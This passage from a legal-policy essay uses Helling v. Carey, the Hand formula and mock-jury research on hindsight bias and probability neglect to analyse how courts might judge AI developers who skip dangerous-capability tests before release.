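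Two of Keating's other papers suggest that lawsuits are not the best way to impose the stricter duties. In *Irreparable Injury and Extraordinary Precaution*, he says that negligence law does not make clear enough that severe and irreparable injuries call for greater precautions. In *Irreparable Injury and the Limits of the Law of Torts*, he argues that tort law is a system of repair and nobody can repair a death, so direct regulation has to fill the gap. A regulator could require the safeguard for the city before the plant opened and put a million people at risk.

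## Helling v. Carey and precautions imposed by courts

Keating would leave most extraordinary precautions to regulators, but in *Helling v. Carey* (1974) the Washington Supreme Court required a whole profession to take a precaution against a rare, irreparable injury. It held two eye doctors liable for not giving a test that their profession did not require, for a disease that affected about one patient in 25,000. That risk is forty times the one-in-a-million level that regulators often treat as negligible, but it is small for a negligence case, and a plaintiff suing an AI developer would have good reason to cite the decision.

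### A patient under 40

Barbara Helling first consulted Dr. Thomas Carey and Dr. Robert Laughlin in 1959 for nearsightedness, and they fitted her with contact lenses. She came back in 1963 with irritation that they blamed on the lenses, and again many times in 1967 and 1968. In October 1968 Dr. Carey measured the pressure in her eyes and tested her field of vision for the first time. She had primary open-angle glaucoma, a disease in which fluid drains poorly from the eye and the rising pressure damages the optic nerve. She was 32 and had lost nearly all her peripheral vision and most of her central vision. Dr. Carey thought she had probably had the disease for at least ten years.

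Experts for both sides agreed that the profession did not require routine pressure tests for patients under 40 unless their symptoms suggested glaucoma. Dr. Carey estimated that glaucoma occurred in at most one in 25,000 people under 40 and 2 to 3% of people over 40. The trial judge refused to instruct the jurors that the profession's standard might be too low, and they found for the doctors.

The Washington Supreme Court reversed. The majority reasoned that the one patient in 25,000 was "entitled to the same protection" as a patient over 40, and that the test was simple, harmless and relatively inexpensive and required no judgment. It held that the doctors were negligent as a matter of law and left only the amount of damages to decide. Judges usually decide breach themselves when the evidence supports only one answer, but here a jury had already found for the doctors.

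### Hand on custom

The majority relied on an opinion by Judge Hand, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), but did not use his formula. The case concerned two barges lost with their coal in a gale off New Jersey. The tugs towing them had no working radio receivers, so their captains missed the weather reports that led other tugs to take shelter. Hand held the tugs' owner liable even though many owners did not supply radios. In the passage the Washington Supreme Court quoted, he accepted that common practice is usually prudent, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices and that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission."

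The quotation fits *Helling* better than Hand's own case. Some tugs carried radios in 1928, and Hand thought there was no settled custom either way. In *Helling* nobody disputed the custom, so the court had to decide whether the whole profession could be wrong.

Most courts would have said that it could not be, at least without expert testimony criticizing it. Peizer (1975), in *Physicians and Surgeons—Malpractice—Court Disregard for the Standard of the Profession*, explains why doctors had this protection. Jurors can seldom judge a medical decision, and courts assumed that doctors' customs came from concern for patients, while business customs often come from the pursuit of profit. Courts made an exception for mistakes that any layperson could recognize, such as leaving a sponge inside a patient.

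### The sum the court did not do

The majority never compared the price of the test with the harm it would prevent. If the test cost $10, doctors would have to spend $250,000 testing 25,000 young patients to find one case, so the test would be cost-justified only if finding that case prevented a loss of more than $250,000. At Dr. Carey's figures for patients over 40, the same test would find a case for every $330 to $500 spent. Giving the young "the same protection" therefore meant spending at least 500 times as much to find each case.

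That might still have been reasonable. Today's official value for preventing a death is about $2 million in 1973 prices, so the glaucoma test is worth its cost if saving a young woman's sight is worth more than an eighth as much as saving her life. At the $200,000 per death that Ford's analysts used in 1973, the test is not worth its cost.

The $250,000 figure assumes that one test finds every case and raises no false alarms. Guirguis-Blake (2005), in *Rationale for the USPSTF Recommendation on Screening for Glaucoma*, calls pressure readings a poor screening tool, because 25 to 50% of people with the disease have normal pressure. Many other people have raised pressure without glaucoma and need further tests. One test in a lifetime isn't enough, since the disease can begin at any age. Justice Robert Utter, who wrote separately in *Helling*, noted that pressure is generally detectable for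 5 to 10 years before it does permanent damage, so a test every five years might be enough.

The next table adds these corrections one at a time. It assumes that one reading in 50 leads to a $50 follow-up examination, that patients take the test four times between the ages of 20 and 40, and that the chance of developing glaucoma over those 20 years is one in 25,000.

| What the sum includes | Cost of each case found |
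|---|---|
| One $10 test that never misses | $250,000 |
| The test misses a quarter to a half of cases | $333,000 to $500,000 |
| False alarms as well | $367,000 to $550,000 |
| Four rounds of testing as well | $1.5 million to $2.2 million |

In the last row, saving a patient's sight would have to be worth between three quarters of a life and slightly more than one life to justify the test. If one in 25,000 was instead the share of young people who had glaucoma at any one time, more of them would develop it over twenty years and repeated tests would do better. Treatment also does not always save sight, which raises the cost again. On these assumptions, the test the court thought so imperative looks like a close call at best.

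Economists took up the case within a few years. A casebook supplement, UNLV's *Chapter 4.B.3*, refers readers to Schwartz and Komesar's *Doctors, Damages and Deterrence* (1978) for a Hand formula analysis. Schwartz and Komesar treat damages as a signal of how much doctors should spend on avoiding injuries. They think the signal is generally too weak, partly because insurers set premiums for groups of doctors instead of basing each doctor's premium on past mistakes. A verdict like the one in *Helling* strengthens the signal, but it helps patients only if the omitted test was worth its cost. If it wasn't, doctors either spend too much on testing or ignore the verdict and compensate the occasional patient who goes blind, which costs less than testing everyone.

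### What doctors have learned since

The medical evidence still does not support the court's confidence in routine glaucoma testing. In 1996, 2005, 2013 and 2022, the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel that advises on screening, found too little evidence to recommend for or against routine glaucoma screening of adults. The 2022 review covered people aged 40 and over, among whom the disease is far more common than in Helling's age group. The task force's *Final Recommendation Statement* notes that not everyone with raised eye pressure has glaucoma or will develop it.

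Healio's *Low diagnostic yield of glaucoma referrals among young adults* (2025) reports that of 6,827 people aged 18 to 40 whom doctors had referred for a glaucoma evaluation, only 8% were diagnosed within two years. This suggests how many false alarms to expect, even among patients already suspected of having the disease. A model based on age, eye pressure and the appearance of the optic nerve separated high-risk from low-risk patients well. According to Kaiser Permanente's *Doctors assess glaucoma risk among younger adults*, the researchers wanted to know whether standard criteria could reduce unnecessary testing as well as blindness.

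Their results point to a better untaken precaution for Helling's own case, which was to test patients who, like her, kept returning with eye trouble that new lenses did not cure. A rate of 8% is about 2,000 times one in 25,000. If as few as one in 500 such patients had glaucoma, a $10 test for them alone would have cost $5,000 per case. Her lawyers could have won on that precaution without asking the court to require tests for every healthy young patient.

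### Justice Utter and liability without fault

Utter agreed with the result but doubted that anyone had been careless. He thought it illogical for judges without medical training to say that doctors who followed all their profession's usual precautions had failed to take reasonable care. He thought the court was really choosing between an innocent patient and a doctor who could have prevented her injury, and wrote that the outcome "approaches that of strict liability." Two other justices joined him.

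He would have imposed liability only if the test was simple, well known and harmless, its results were definitive, early detection allowed doctors to arrest the disease, and the damage was irreversible if the disease went undetected for a long time.

Utter's view makes better sense of the award than the majority's. If the sums above are roughly right, the doctors may have acted reasonably, and the case for making them pay is that they could spread the cost through insurance and a blind patient could not. But this argument depends on the defendant being able to bear the loss. It would support compensating someone injured by a chatbot, but it would help the victims of a $200 billion catastrophe much less if the developer had $5 billion.

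### The legislature answers

Doctors asked the Washington legislature to undo the decision, and in 1975 it passed a law, now *RCW 4.24.290*, on what a malpractice plaintiff must prove. According to a House committee report quoted by Peizer, the bill as introduced would have restored the standards that applied before *Helling*. That version measured a doctor by the skill and care that others in the profession *practiced*. The legislature amended it, and the final text refers to the skill, care and learning they *possessed*.

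In the Washington Supreme Court's *Gates v. Jensen* (1979), Elisabeth Gates was 54 and severely nearsighted when a doctor measured her eye pressure and found it borderline for glaucoma. He could not see her optic nerves clearly, but he did not dilate her pupils or test her field of vision, although both steps were inexpensive and safe. She became functionally blind. The majority held that the statute left *Helling* in place because it referred to the skill that eye doctors *possessed*, and they possessed the skill to do these tests whether or not they usually did them. Justice James Dolliver dissented on this point, quoting the House report and calling the jury instruction that the majority approved "absolutely contrary to the mandate of the legislature." Dolliver was probably right about what the legislators wanted, though the majority could point to the statute's wording.

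*Gates* was also an easier case than *Helling*, because the court required the extra tests only when earlier ones were inconclusive or an abnormality had raised "a red flag of warning." This limit removes most of the cost of testing healthy people.

A second statute, from 1976, requires the care expected of a "reasonably prudent" health care provider. In the Washington Supreme Court's *Harris v. Groth* (1983), Utter, now writing for the majority, found that legislators had considered "average" and chosen "reasonably prudent" instead. He concluded that what doctors actually do is only some evidence of what is prudent. Barbara Harris, another glaucoma patient, still lost because of flaws in her proposed jury instruction. It would have let jurors speculate about any "additional tests," when her case concerned only one, and it did not define the standard as what a prudent *ophthalmologist* would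 have done.

The most important part of *Harris* for a catastrophic risk is a footnote in which Utter wrote that laypeople may weigh a medical procedure's costs and benefits for themselves only when experts have proved the costs and probabilities in "relatively exact quantitative terms" and no significant judgment is involved. Otherwise they need an expert to testify that the procedure was or wasn't prudent. *Helling* remained good law in Washington, but as an exception.

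### Other states and the doctors themselves

Few courts elsewhere have declared an entire profession negligent as a matter of law. More have accepted the broader idea that custom does not settle what care a doctor owes. In *The Quiet Demise of Deference to Custom* (2000), the law professor Philip Peters counted a dozen states that had expressly rejected deference to medical custom and nine more that had restated their standard in terms of reasonableness. *Helling v. Carey Revisited* (Nelson 2002) proposed a reasonable-physician standard, partly because insurers were pressing doctors to ration care and a custom shaped by rationing is poor evidence of what patients need.

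In 1992, two courts disagreed about whether plaintiffs in contaminated-blood cases could challenge the profession's standard. In *Osborn v. Irwin Memorial Blood Bank*, a child had contracted HIV from a transfusion in 1983, before there was a test for the virus. His family argued that the blood bank should have used an existing hepatitis test as a rough substitute. A California appeals court refused to let the family attack a practice that the whole profession followed. In *United Blood Services v. Quintana*, the Supreme Court of Colorado treated compliance with the profession's standard as evidence of due care, which a plaintiff could rebut with expert testimony that the standard was deficient.

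The court in *Helling* may also have misjudged the custom it overrode. Jerry Wiley surveyed ophthalmologists for *The Impact of Judicial Decisions on Professional Conduct* (1981) and ranked 17 states by how often doctors routinely tested patients under 40. Washington came thirteenth in 1973, the year before the decision, and fifth in 1977. So some doctors were already giving the test when the experts testified that the profession did not require it. That testimony could be true even if many doctors chose to give the test, but evidence that they did would have weakened the defendants' case.

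Washington's largest increase came in the year after the decision, but testing rose in other states too, and Wiley credited *Helling* with only a small fraction of the change. His estimate may be too low, because doctors in other states could have tested more for fear that their own courts would follow. Either way, it is hard to find strong evidence that one court changed a profession's habits.

### Utter's conditions applied to AI

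A plaintiff might argue that an AI developer should have run a dangerous-capability test before releasing a model. Such a test checks whether the model can, for example, guide a novice through making a pathogen or break into a secured computer.

| Utter's condition | Eye-pressure test | Dangerous-capability test |
|---|---|---|
| Simple and well known | Yes | Automated question sets are; trials with human volunteers are not |
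| Harmless | Almost; it can scratch the eye | Usually, if engineers isolate the model, though it may delay useful products |
| Definitive | No, though the court thought so | No |
| Harm avertable after detection | Often | Often, if the developer still controls the model |
| Irreversible if missed | Yes | Yes, for mass death or published weights |

The condition about irreversibility holds more strongly for AI than for glaucoma. A patient's eye pressure may rise for years before she loses her sight, which gives doctors several chances to catch it, whereas a developer that publishes a model's weights can only catch a problem in time if it does so before publication. Detecting a problem also helps, because the developer can delay the release, add safeguards or limit access. It helps less if a thief already has the weights or a rival is about to release an equally capable model.

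The main weakness of testing a model is accuracy. A model that does badly on a test may do much better after an attacker improves the prompts or trains it further, just as a normal pressure reading does not rule out glaucoma. A high score doesn't prove that people will use the model to cause harm, either. Somebody has to interpret the result, so the majority's phrase "no judgment factor" does not fit this kind of test.

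Under the Hand formula, an imperfect test may still be well worth running. If a test would lower the chance of a pandemic that kills ten million people by one in 25,000, it prevents about $5.7 billion of expected harm at the official value of a life. The corrections that made the glaucoma test doubtful raised its cost up to ninefold, but a $150 million test would still cost far less than the harm it prevents after a correction of that size. The AI plaintiff, however, has no accepted figure like the one in 25,000. In *Helling* that figure came from the defendant's own testimony, and nobody disputed it. No AI developer is likely to concede such a probability for a pandemic, so the plaintiff's experts would have to defend their own estimate in detail.

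That makes a ruling as a matter of law unlikely for dangerous-capability testing in general, since neither the probabilities nor the benefit is close to exact. Such a ruling is more plausible for a narrow omission. Suppose a developer owns an automated set of biology questions that costs $100,000 to run, and it tested an early version of a model but not the more capable version it released. The cost is exact, and running the test takes no expert judgment. The break-even probability of preventing ten million deaths is about one in 1.4 billion, so even a very skeptical estimate of the test's value would justify running it.

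*Gates* suggests how a plaintiff could argue for more testing without demanding every possible test. Developers would run cheap tests on every model and expensive trials only when a cheap test raised a warning or gave an unclear result. A developer that saw a warning and did no further testing would be in the same position as the doctor in *Gates*.

Peizer listed many medical tests as simple, cheap and safe as the glaucoma test, including blood counts, urine tests and electrocardiograms, and worried that doctors would have to give all of them to everyone. An AI developer could likewise face hundreds of cheap tests, each worthwhile alone, that together delay a release for months. A court that considers one omitted test in each lawsuit will not take that combined delay into account.

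His other caution concerns courts that turn one case into a rule. In 1927 Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a driver at a railroad crossing must stop, look and listen, and perhaps get out of the car. Seven years later, in *Pokora v. Wabash Railway*, Justice Cardozo pointed out that getting out could be futile or even dangerous, and urged particular care in framing such rules without a "background of experience." There is very little experience behind AI testing. A question set that separates dangerous models from safe ones this year may be too easy to do so next year, and a court order naming that question set would then require a useless test.

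### When a developer pleads industry practice

A developer sued for not running a test will point out that nobody else in the industry runs it. Under the ordinary rule of *The T.J. Hooper*, this is only evidence of reasonable care. To get the stronger protection that doctors have in some states, the developer would have to persuade a court that building AI models counts as a profession for this purpose. That would be difficult, because AI developers have no licensing body or shared duty to the people their models affect, and courts have mostly declined to recognize malpractice claims against computer programmers. AI developers also compete to release models quickly, so their customs are more like those of the tug owners in *The T.J. Hooper* than those of doctors.

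In *The Path to The T.J. Hooper* (1992), the law professor Richard Epstein defended custom as a standard of care between parties who deal with each other, since customers can insist on the safety they are willing to pay for. He gave custom much less weight when the victims are strangers. The barge owners in *The T.J. Hooper* could choose their tugs, and Helling could in principle have asked for a test, but the victims of an engineered pandemic would have had no dealings with the AI developer. On Epstein's reasoning, custom deserved more respect in those two cases than it would in a suit over an AI catastrophe.

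Industry practice can also help the plaintiff. If several large developers already run a test, this shows that it is affordable and technically feasible, and a company that skipped it has to explain why. The risk-assessment summaries that California requires will make it easier to compare developers' practices. A smaller developer might reply that a test its richest rivals can afford would ruin it, but the size of the danger depends on the model, and a company that can pay to train a frontier model can usually pay to test it.

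If no developer runs the test, the plaintiff needs a qualified witness to testify that the whole industry is wrong. Helling won without one, but after *Harris* and under rules of evidence like the federal ones, an AI plaintiff probably could not, unless the developer had skipped something as obvious as the $100,000 question set. Such witnesses should be easier to find than they were among ophthalmologists in 1974, since researchers such as Hubinger and Coxon have publicly criticized the industry's course. They would still have to show that the test would have caught the danger at issue.

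## How jurors and judges weigh small chances of severe harm

In *Helling*, a jury found for the eye doctors and the judges overruled it. In experiments, though, jurors are usually harder on defendants than judges are, especially when they know an accident has happened. Knowing the outcome produces hindsight bias, the tendency to judge a harm as more foreseeable once it has occurred. Most of the evidence comes from mock jurors, ordinary people who read a short account of an invented case and give a verdict.

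### The railroad and the river

For *What Juries Can't Do Well* (1998), the psychologist Reid Hastie and Viscusi, an economist, gave one such case to 95 state judges and 277 citizens recruited by a survey firm. In the case, federal safety officials had ordered a railroad to stop running freight trains on a section of track until it made improvements costing $2.3 million.

Some participants read only that much and decided whether to lift the order. The others also read that the railroad had kept running trains, which was legal because the order had not yet taken effect, and that an accident had then damaged a river and the homes and businesses along it. The railroad already owed compensation, and these participants decided whether it should pay punitive damages as well. Both groups also estimated how likely a serious accident would have seemed beforehand.

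| | Jurors, no accident yet | Jurors, after the accident | Judges, no accident yet | Judges, after the accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruled against the railroad | 33% | 67% | 15% | 25% |
| Average estimate of the chance of an accident | 34% | 59% | 20% | 36% |

Learning of the accident doubled the share of jurors who ruled against the railroad. The rise among judges was not statistically significant, though Hastie and Viscusi expect it would have been in a larger sample. The judges' probability estimates nearly doubled too, and that change was significant. So the judges were also prone to hindsight bias, and they differed from the jurors mainly in how they applied the legal rule to their estimates.

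The judges who knew about the accident also knew it had caused a $24 million loss, so the repair was worth its cost if it lowered the chance of such an accident by at least 9.6 percentage points. About half of the judges ruled against the railroad when, by their own estimates, the repair was worth at least 3.65 times its cost, and none did when it was worth less. This pattern is sensible because punitive damages require more than negligence.

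Hastie and Viscusi told some jurors that the loss was $24 million and others that it was $240,000. The two groups ruled against the railroad at almost the same rate, 68% and 66%. With a $240,000 loss, the repair would have saved only about a tenth of its cost even if the accident had been certain. The jurors did respond to their estimates of the accident's probability. In each group, about a quarter of those with the lowest estimates ruled against the railroad, and all of those with the highest did. But the jurors took almost no account of L, the size of the loss, which distinguishes a catastrophe from an ordinary accident.

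### Lempert's objections and Exxon's money

Richard Lempert, a law professor and sociologist, attacked the study's design and its funding in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damages Awards* (1999). The design does have weaknesses. One group of participants decided whether to lift a regulator's order and the other decided whether to punish a company, and neither question was about negligence. The instructions on punitive damages also required that the danger "must in fact have eventuated," so the accident was legally relevant to the second question but could not be relevant to the first.

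The comparison doesn't show which verdicts were correct, either. Of the 47 judges who considered the order before any accident, 37 put the chance of one at 10% or more. Had they known the loss would be $24 million, their own estimates would have justified the cost of the repair, yet only seven of the 47 would have kept the order in place. Perhaps the people who judged without hindsight were too lenient. The judges also knew that their answers would be discussed in a law-and-economics course they were about to attend, which may have encouraged them to think like economists.

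Hastie and Viscusi disclosed support from Exxon, the National Science Foundation and a center at Harvard. Exxon was then appealing a $5 billion punitive verdict over the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, which they mention in the article as a case where jurors were likely to overreact. When the Supreme Court decided that dispute in *Exxon Shipping v. Baker* (2008), it declined to rely on mock-jury research that Exxon had partly paid for.

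An earlier study that tested negligence directly also supports the finding about hindsight. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked college students about a city that could hire someone to operate a drawbridge during the winter, when the danger of flooding was fairly low. Among students asked to judge beforehand, 24% thought the city should hire the operator. Among students who learned that a barge had hit the bridge and caused damage along the river, 57% thought the city should have done so.

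The claim that judges do much better than jurors is less certain. Theodore Eisenberg and colleagues compared thousands of real trials in *Juries, Judges, and Punitive Damages* (2002) and found that judges and juries awarded punitive damages at about the same rate. This only partly answers Hastie and Viscusi, because judges and juries hear different kinds of cases.

### The penalty for having done the analysis

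Viscusi went on to study how people treat companies that weigh safety against cost. Jaeger (2021), in *The Empirical Reasonable Person*, summarizes three of his papers:

- In *How Do Judges Think About Risk?* (1999), judges gave more economically rational answers than laypeople did, but substantial minorities of them still reached irrational conclusions.
- In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), mock jurors often awarded punitive damages against companies that had explicitly compared costs and benefits.
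- In *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* (2001), people making hypothetical business decisions consistently said that they would take precautions that cost more than they saved. They also often punished companies for having done a cost-benefit analysis.

Viscusi's negligence cases included unlikely accidents with large losses, which are the cases most like an AI catastrophe. If people spending a hypothetical company's money want more safety than the Hand formula requires, they will probably expect it from a defendant too.

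In the 2000 paper, companies that had put a higher value on a human life in their analysis tended to receive larger punitive awards, apparently because jurors used the figure as a starting point. An AI developer that valued each death at the official $14.2 million could therefore face a larger award than one that used the $200,000 in Ford's 1973 analysis.

Hastie and Viscusi attribute this penalty to hostility toward mathematics in matters of safety. The legal rules may explain part of it. Jurors can award punitive damages for recklessness only if the defendant was conscious of a grave danger, and a written risk analysis is among the best evidence of that awareness. Francesco Margoni and Teneille Brown found a similar effect for ordinary negligence in *Jurors Use Mental State Information to Assess Breach in Negligence Cases* (2023). Their participants were more likely to hold a defendant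 liable if the defendant believed the risk was high, although in theory only the defendant's outward conduct should matter.

Either explanation gives a developer a reason not to write down its estimate of the chance of a catastrophe, which adds to Ramakrishnan's worry that liability discourages companies from looking for danger. But the companies in these studies had generally analyzed a precaution and then skipped it, so the results are poor evidence about how jurors would treat a developer that did the analysis and paid for the precaution it supported.

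### What other companies do

Christopher Brett Jaeger, a lawyer and psychologist, ran four experiments for the 2021 article. Only the first two tested whether cost-justification mattered. Each participant judged four negligence cases. In one, a man was burned when a chemical truck without reinforced sides was in a crash. Reinforced trucks would have prevented $50,000 of expected harm and cost either $25,000 or $75,000 more than the trucks the company bought. Participants also read that either 10% or 90% of companies in the same position would have bought the safer trucks.

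Among the 99 people in the first experiment, 77% found the defendant negligent when most others would have taken the precaution, and 49% did when few would have. Whether the precaution was worth its cost made no significant difference. Jaeger then tested a much larger economic contrast on a new group of 111 people, in which a $100,000 precaution would prevent either $900,000 or about $11,000 of expected harm. Whether the precaution was worth its cost still had no effect. The average negligence rating was 13.5 out of 21 when it was and 13.7 when it was not.

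The other two experiments, with 60 and 53 people, left out costs and varied the share of others who would have been more careful, from 0% to 90%. Participants judged the defendant fairly steadily more negligent as that share rose.

The weight jurors give to custom helps developers that do what their rivals do, at the expense of potential victims. If a whole industry skipped a test, each member would have a strong argument to make to jurors. But jurors do not treat custom as a complete defense. In the first experiment, 42% of participants found the defendant negligent even though its conduct was both customary and cost-justified. Some of them may in effect have been applying strict liability.

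### Varying the burden, the probability and the loss

Jaeger, in *The Hand Formula's Unequal Inputs* (2025), reports five experiments with 1,046 people, each of whom read one case that stated B, P and L in plain language. Jaeger aimed to compare the Hand formula with rights-based theories like Weinrib's, which Jaeger calls Kantian. Costs began to affect participants' judgments when Jaeger left custom out of the case.

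The low burden was always smaller than the expected harm and the high burden was always larger, so the Hand formula's answer depended only on which burden a participant saw. Any further effect of P or L had to come from something other than the formula.

| Case | People | Burden (B) | Probability (P) | Loss (L) | What changed the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer causes a landslide that destroys a neighbor's barn | 214 | $6 or $100,000 | 0.2% or 20% | $4,000 or $400,000 | B and P |
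| Man builds a cricket field without netting, and a ball hits a person in the park next door | 199 | $4 or $14,400 | 1% or 40% | $600 or $24,000 | B, P and L |
| The same, but a company runs the field | 209 | $4 or $14,400 | 1% or 40% | $600 or $24,000 | P |
| Landslide again | 215 | $90 or $9,000 | 0.6% or 60% | $22,500 or $10,000, paired with P | B and P |
| Landslide, with the arithmetic worked out for the reader | 209 | $90 or $9,000 | 0.6% or 60% | $22,500 or $10,000, paired with P | B and P |

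People weighed costs against benefits to some extent, except when the defendant was a company. Probability affected their judgments beyond its role in the Hand formula in every experiment, but the size of the loss had such a separate effect in only one. In the first landslide case, a hundredfold increase in probability raised the average negligence rating from 4.67 to 5.63 on an eight-point scale, while a hundredfold increase in the loss raised it from 5.14 to 5.16.

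Many verdicts fit neither theory. In the cricket case with an individual defendant, 69% of participants found him negligent for not spending $14,400 to remove a 1% chance of a $600 injury, an expected harm of $6. B, P and L together never explained more than 21% of the variation in people's judgments.

Jaeger suggests that the emphasis on probability fits either a Kantian concern about imposing risk or the way people generally think about losses. Most people would rather face a 45% chance of losing $6,000 than a 90% chance of losing $3,000, although the expected loss is the same. Jurors may likewise think it worse to impose a likely small loss than an unlikely large one.

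If that holds for much bigger losses, a plaintiff who relies on tail risk has a serious problem. Suppose one developer runs a 20% risk of a $1 billion loss and another runs a 0.1% risk of a $200 billion loss. The expected harm is $200 million in both cases, but jurors like Jaeger's would probably judge the first developer more harshly. This extrapolates far beyond the experiments, however, because the smallest probability they tested was 0.2% and Jaeger deliberately left out deaths, which people resist putting a price on.

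### Verdicts on a page and verdicts in a courtroom

These participants all decided alone after reading a few hundred words, while real jurors hear days or weeks of testimony and then argue with one another. Jaeger acknowledges both limits and cites research that makes them less worrying. Robert MacCoun's review *Comparing Legal Factfinders* (2005) reports that mock-jury results depend little on whether people read a case, hear it or watch it on video.

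Hastie, David Schkade and John Payne found that 91% of mock jurors had a verdict in mind before deliberating, and only 23% of those with a definite verdict changed it. The chance that a jury reached a given verdict was roughly proportional to the share of jurors who favored it at the start. If that is right, juries would have ruled against the railroad about as often as individual jurors did. Deliberation may even make money awards worse. In *Deliberating About Dollars* (2000), Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Daniel Kahneman found that mock juries tended to settle on larger punitive awards than their typical member had favored beforehand.

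None of this research involved a catastrophe. A trial over mass death would involve far more evidence and stronger feelings than any experiment has, so the general finding that realism matters little may not apply.

### When fear crowds out probability

Jaeger's participants cared more about probability than about loss, but their cases involved barns and cricket injuries. When an outcome is frightening, people often respond to its mere possibility, a tendency Sunstein named in his 2002 article *Probability Neglect*. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid a painful but harmless shock. The median was $7 for a 1% chance of the shock and $10 for a 99% chance. For a $20 loss at the same probabilities, the medians were $1 and $18.

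An AI catastrophe seems more like the shock than the $20. A juror who pictures a pandemic that kills her children may react much the same way whether an expert puts the chance at one in a thousand or one in a million. If so, lawyers' descriptions of the harm could matter more than the expert's number, which is a reason to keep vivid scenarios out of the testimony. Jaeger's results are also an uncertain guide, because jurors might dismiss an unlikely financial collapse but refuse to tolerate an equally unlikely plague.

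Hastie and Viscusi review evidence that people tend to overestimate a small risk when somebody points it out and ignore it otherwise. In a lawsuit the plaintiff points out the risk, so jurors will probably exaggerate it. People also pay extra to eliminate a risk completely. In one survey about household chemicals, consumers valued cutting the chance of injury from 5 in 10,000 to zero more than cutting it from 15 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000, although the second cut was twice as large.

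A preference for zero risk would hurt a careful developer. In Ramakrishnan's example, the comprehensive safety regime lowers the risk of catastrophe from 2% to 0.1%. Jurors who want zero risk may focus on the remaining 0.1% and give the developer little credit for removing 95% of the risk.

Hastie and Viscusi also predict that jurors will be harshest when the probability is uncertain, because people dislike ambiguity. They infer this from studies of people's own choices, and the railroad study did not test it. They think the law should instead be more lenient when a risk was hard to estimate, because taking the right amount of care is harder. This argument is persuasive for someone who could not have learned more, but less so for a developer that could have reduced the uncertainty by testing its model.

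### A thousand deaths and ten million

People also have trouble feeling the difference between large numbers. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to keep migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Exxon paid for that research too, and had an interest in showing that such surveys were unreliable measures of environmental damage.

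Studies involving human lives give similar results. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1997), David Fetherstonhaugh, Paul Slovic and colleagues described aid that would save 4,500 refugees. People valued the aid more when the refugee camp held 11,000 people than when it held 250,000, as if the share of people saved mattered more than the number.

A larger number of victims can even reduce punishment. In experiments reported in *The Scope-Severity Paradox* (2011), Loran Nordgren and Mary-Hunter McDonnell found that people recommended harsher punishment for a fraud with three victims than for one with thirty. They also found that in jury verdicts in toxic-substance cases, defendants who had harmed more people tended to pay less in punitive damages. They thought this happens because a few victims are easier to imagine as individuals. Real cases differ in many other ways, so the verdicts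 are weaker evidence than the experiments.

People may not see extinction as uniquely bad either. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber described three futures: no disaster, a disaster that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Only about a quarter of the respondents in one sample thought the step from the second to the third was worse than the step from the first to the second. If only people now alive count, the majority was right, because the first step kills four times as many people. More respondents judged the step to extinction worse after thinking about the long-term future.

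In a negligence suit, the large L that a plaintiff's calculation depends on may therefore have little effect on the verdict. Under the Hand formula, a precaution against ten million deaths is worth a thousand times as much as an equally effective one against ten thousand, but jurors may regard both losses as terrible. This insensitivity to scale makes fanaticism less likely among jurors than under the formula. It may also lead them to blame a developer too little for ignoring the largest dangers.

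### After a catastrophe and after a near miss

Even an unbiased juror should change her estimate of a risk after a disaster. Suppose she is at first 99% sure that the chance of a catastrophe was one in a million, but allows a 1% chance that a worried expert, who put it at 10%, was right. Her average estimate is about 0.1%. If the catastrophe then happens, she should become 99.9% sure that the expert was right, because the event was 100,000 times more likely under the expert's estimate.

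A juror who thinks the danger was greater after learning that a catastrophe happened is being rational. But breach depends on what a reasonable developer would have concluded beforehand, when 0.1% was the best estimate, so she has to set aside a belief she has good reason to hold. This is harder in a catastrophe case than in a truck accident case because the experts disagreed so much at the start. When everyone agrees on the odds, as with a lottery, people learn nothing about them from the outcome.

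If no catastrophe occurs, her confidence in the worried expert should fall only from 1% to 0.9%. Real people may become much more complacent. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found that participants rated a manager whose space mission had escaped disaster by luck more like one whose mission had simply succeeded than like one whose mission had failed. People who knew about an earlier near miss were also more willing to take the same risk again.

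This makes Weil's proposal of punitive damages for near misses harder to carry out. In those cases, the model would have hurt one user without causing a disaster, and jurors might take that as proof that the danger was exaggerated. After a real catastrophe, jurors would exaggerate the danger, and some of them would probably have lost relatives. A meta-analysis by Jennifer Robbennolt, *Outcome Severity and Judgments of "Responsibility"* (2000), found that people hold a wrongdoer more responsible when the outcome is worse. Juries would therefore be most lenient after near misses, when damages could still change the developer's behavior, and harshest after a catastrophe, when the developer could not pay.

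### Juries and AI systems

Experiments with AI defendants are scarce, and existing ones concern ordinary accidents. *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability* (2025), by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, reports three experiments with a total of 5,000 people. Participants read about crashes in which a self-driving car was not at fault, and they held its maker more liable than they held a human driver or the maker of an ordinary car in the same position. The self-driving car drew their attention, so they thought more about what it could have done to avoid the crash.

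After a catastrophe, jurors could easily imagine another test, filter or delay, and may think the AI developer should have taken that precaution because it is easy to imagine. That makes it more important to ask what each precaution would have cost and how much it would have achieved.

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Michael Bernstein and colleagues had mock jurors consider a radiologist who missed a brain bleed or a cancer. The jurors sided with the patient more often if an AI system had flagged the problem than if the radiologist had used no AI. The effect shrank when jurors learned how often the system raised false alarms. An AI developer whose internal tests flagged a danger would face the same difficulty. Its best defense would be evidence of how often such tests flag models that turn out to be harmless, though nobody may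 have that figure for new models.

### Warnings and worked sums

Kamin and Rachlinski found that warning participants about hindsight bias, the simplest remedy, had no appreciable effect on any judgment. The warning said that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked participants to think of the other ways events could have turned out. Jurors also often misunderstand instructions. Edith Greene and Michael Johns found in *Jurors' Use of Instructions on Negligence* (2001) that fewer than 40% of participants could pick out the correct definition of negligence from a list.

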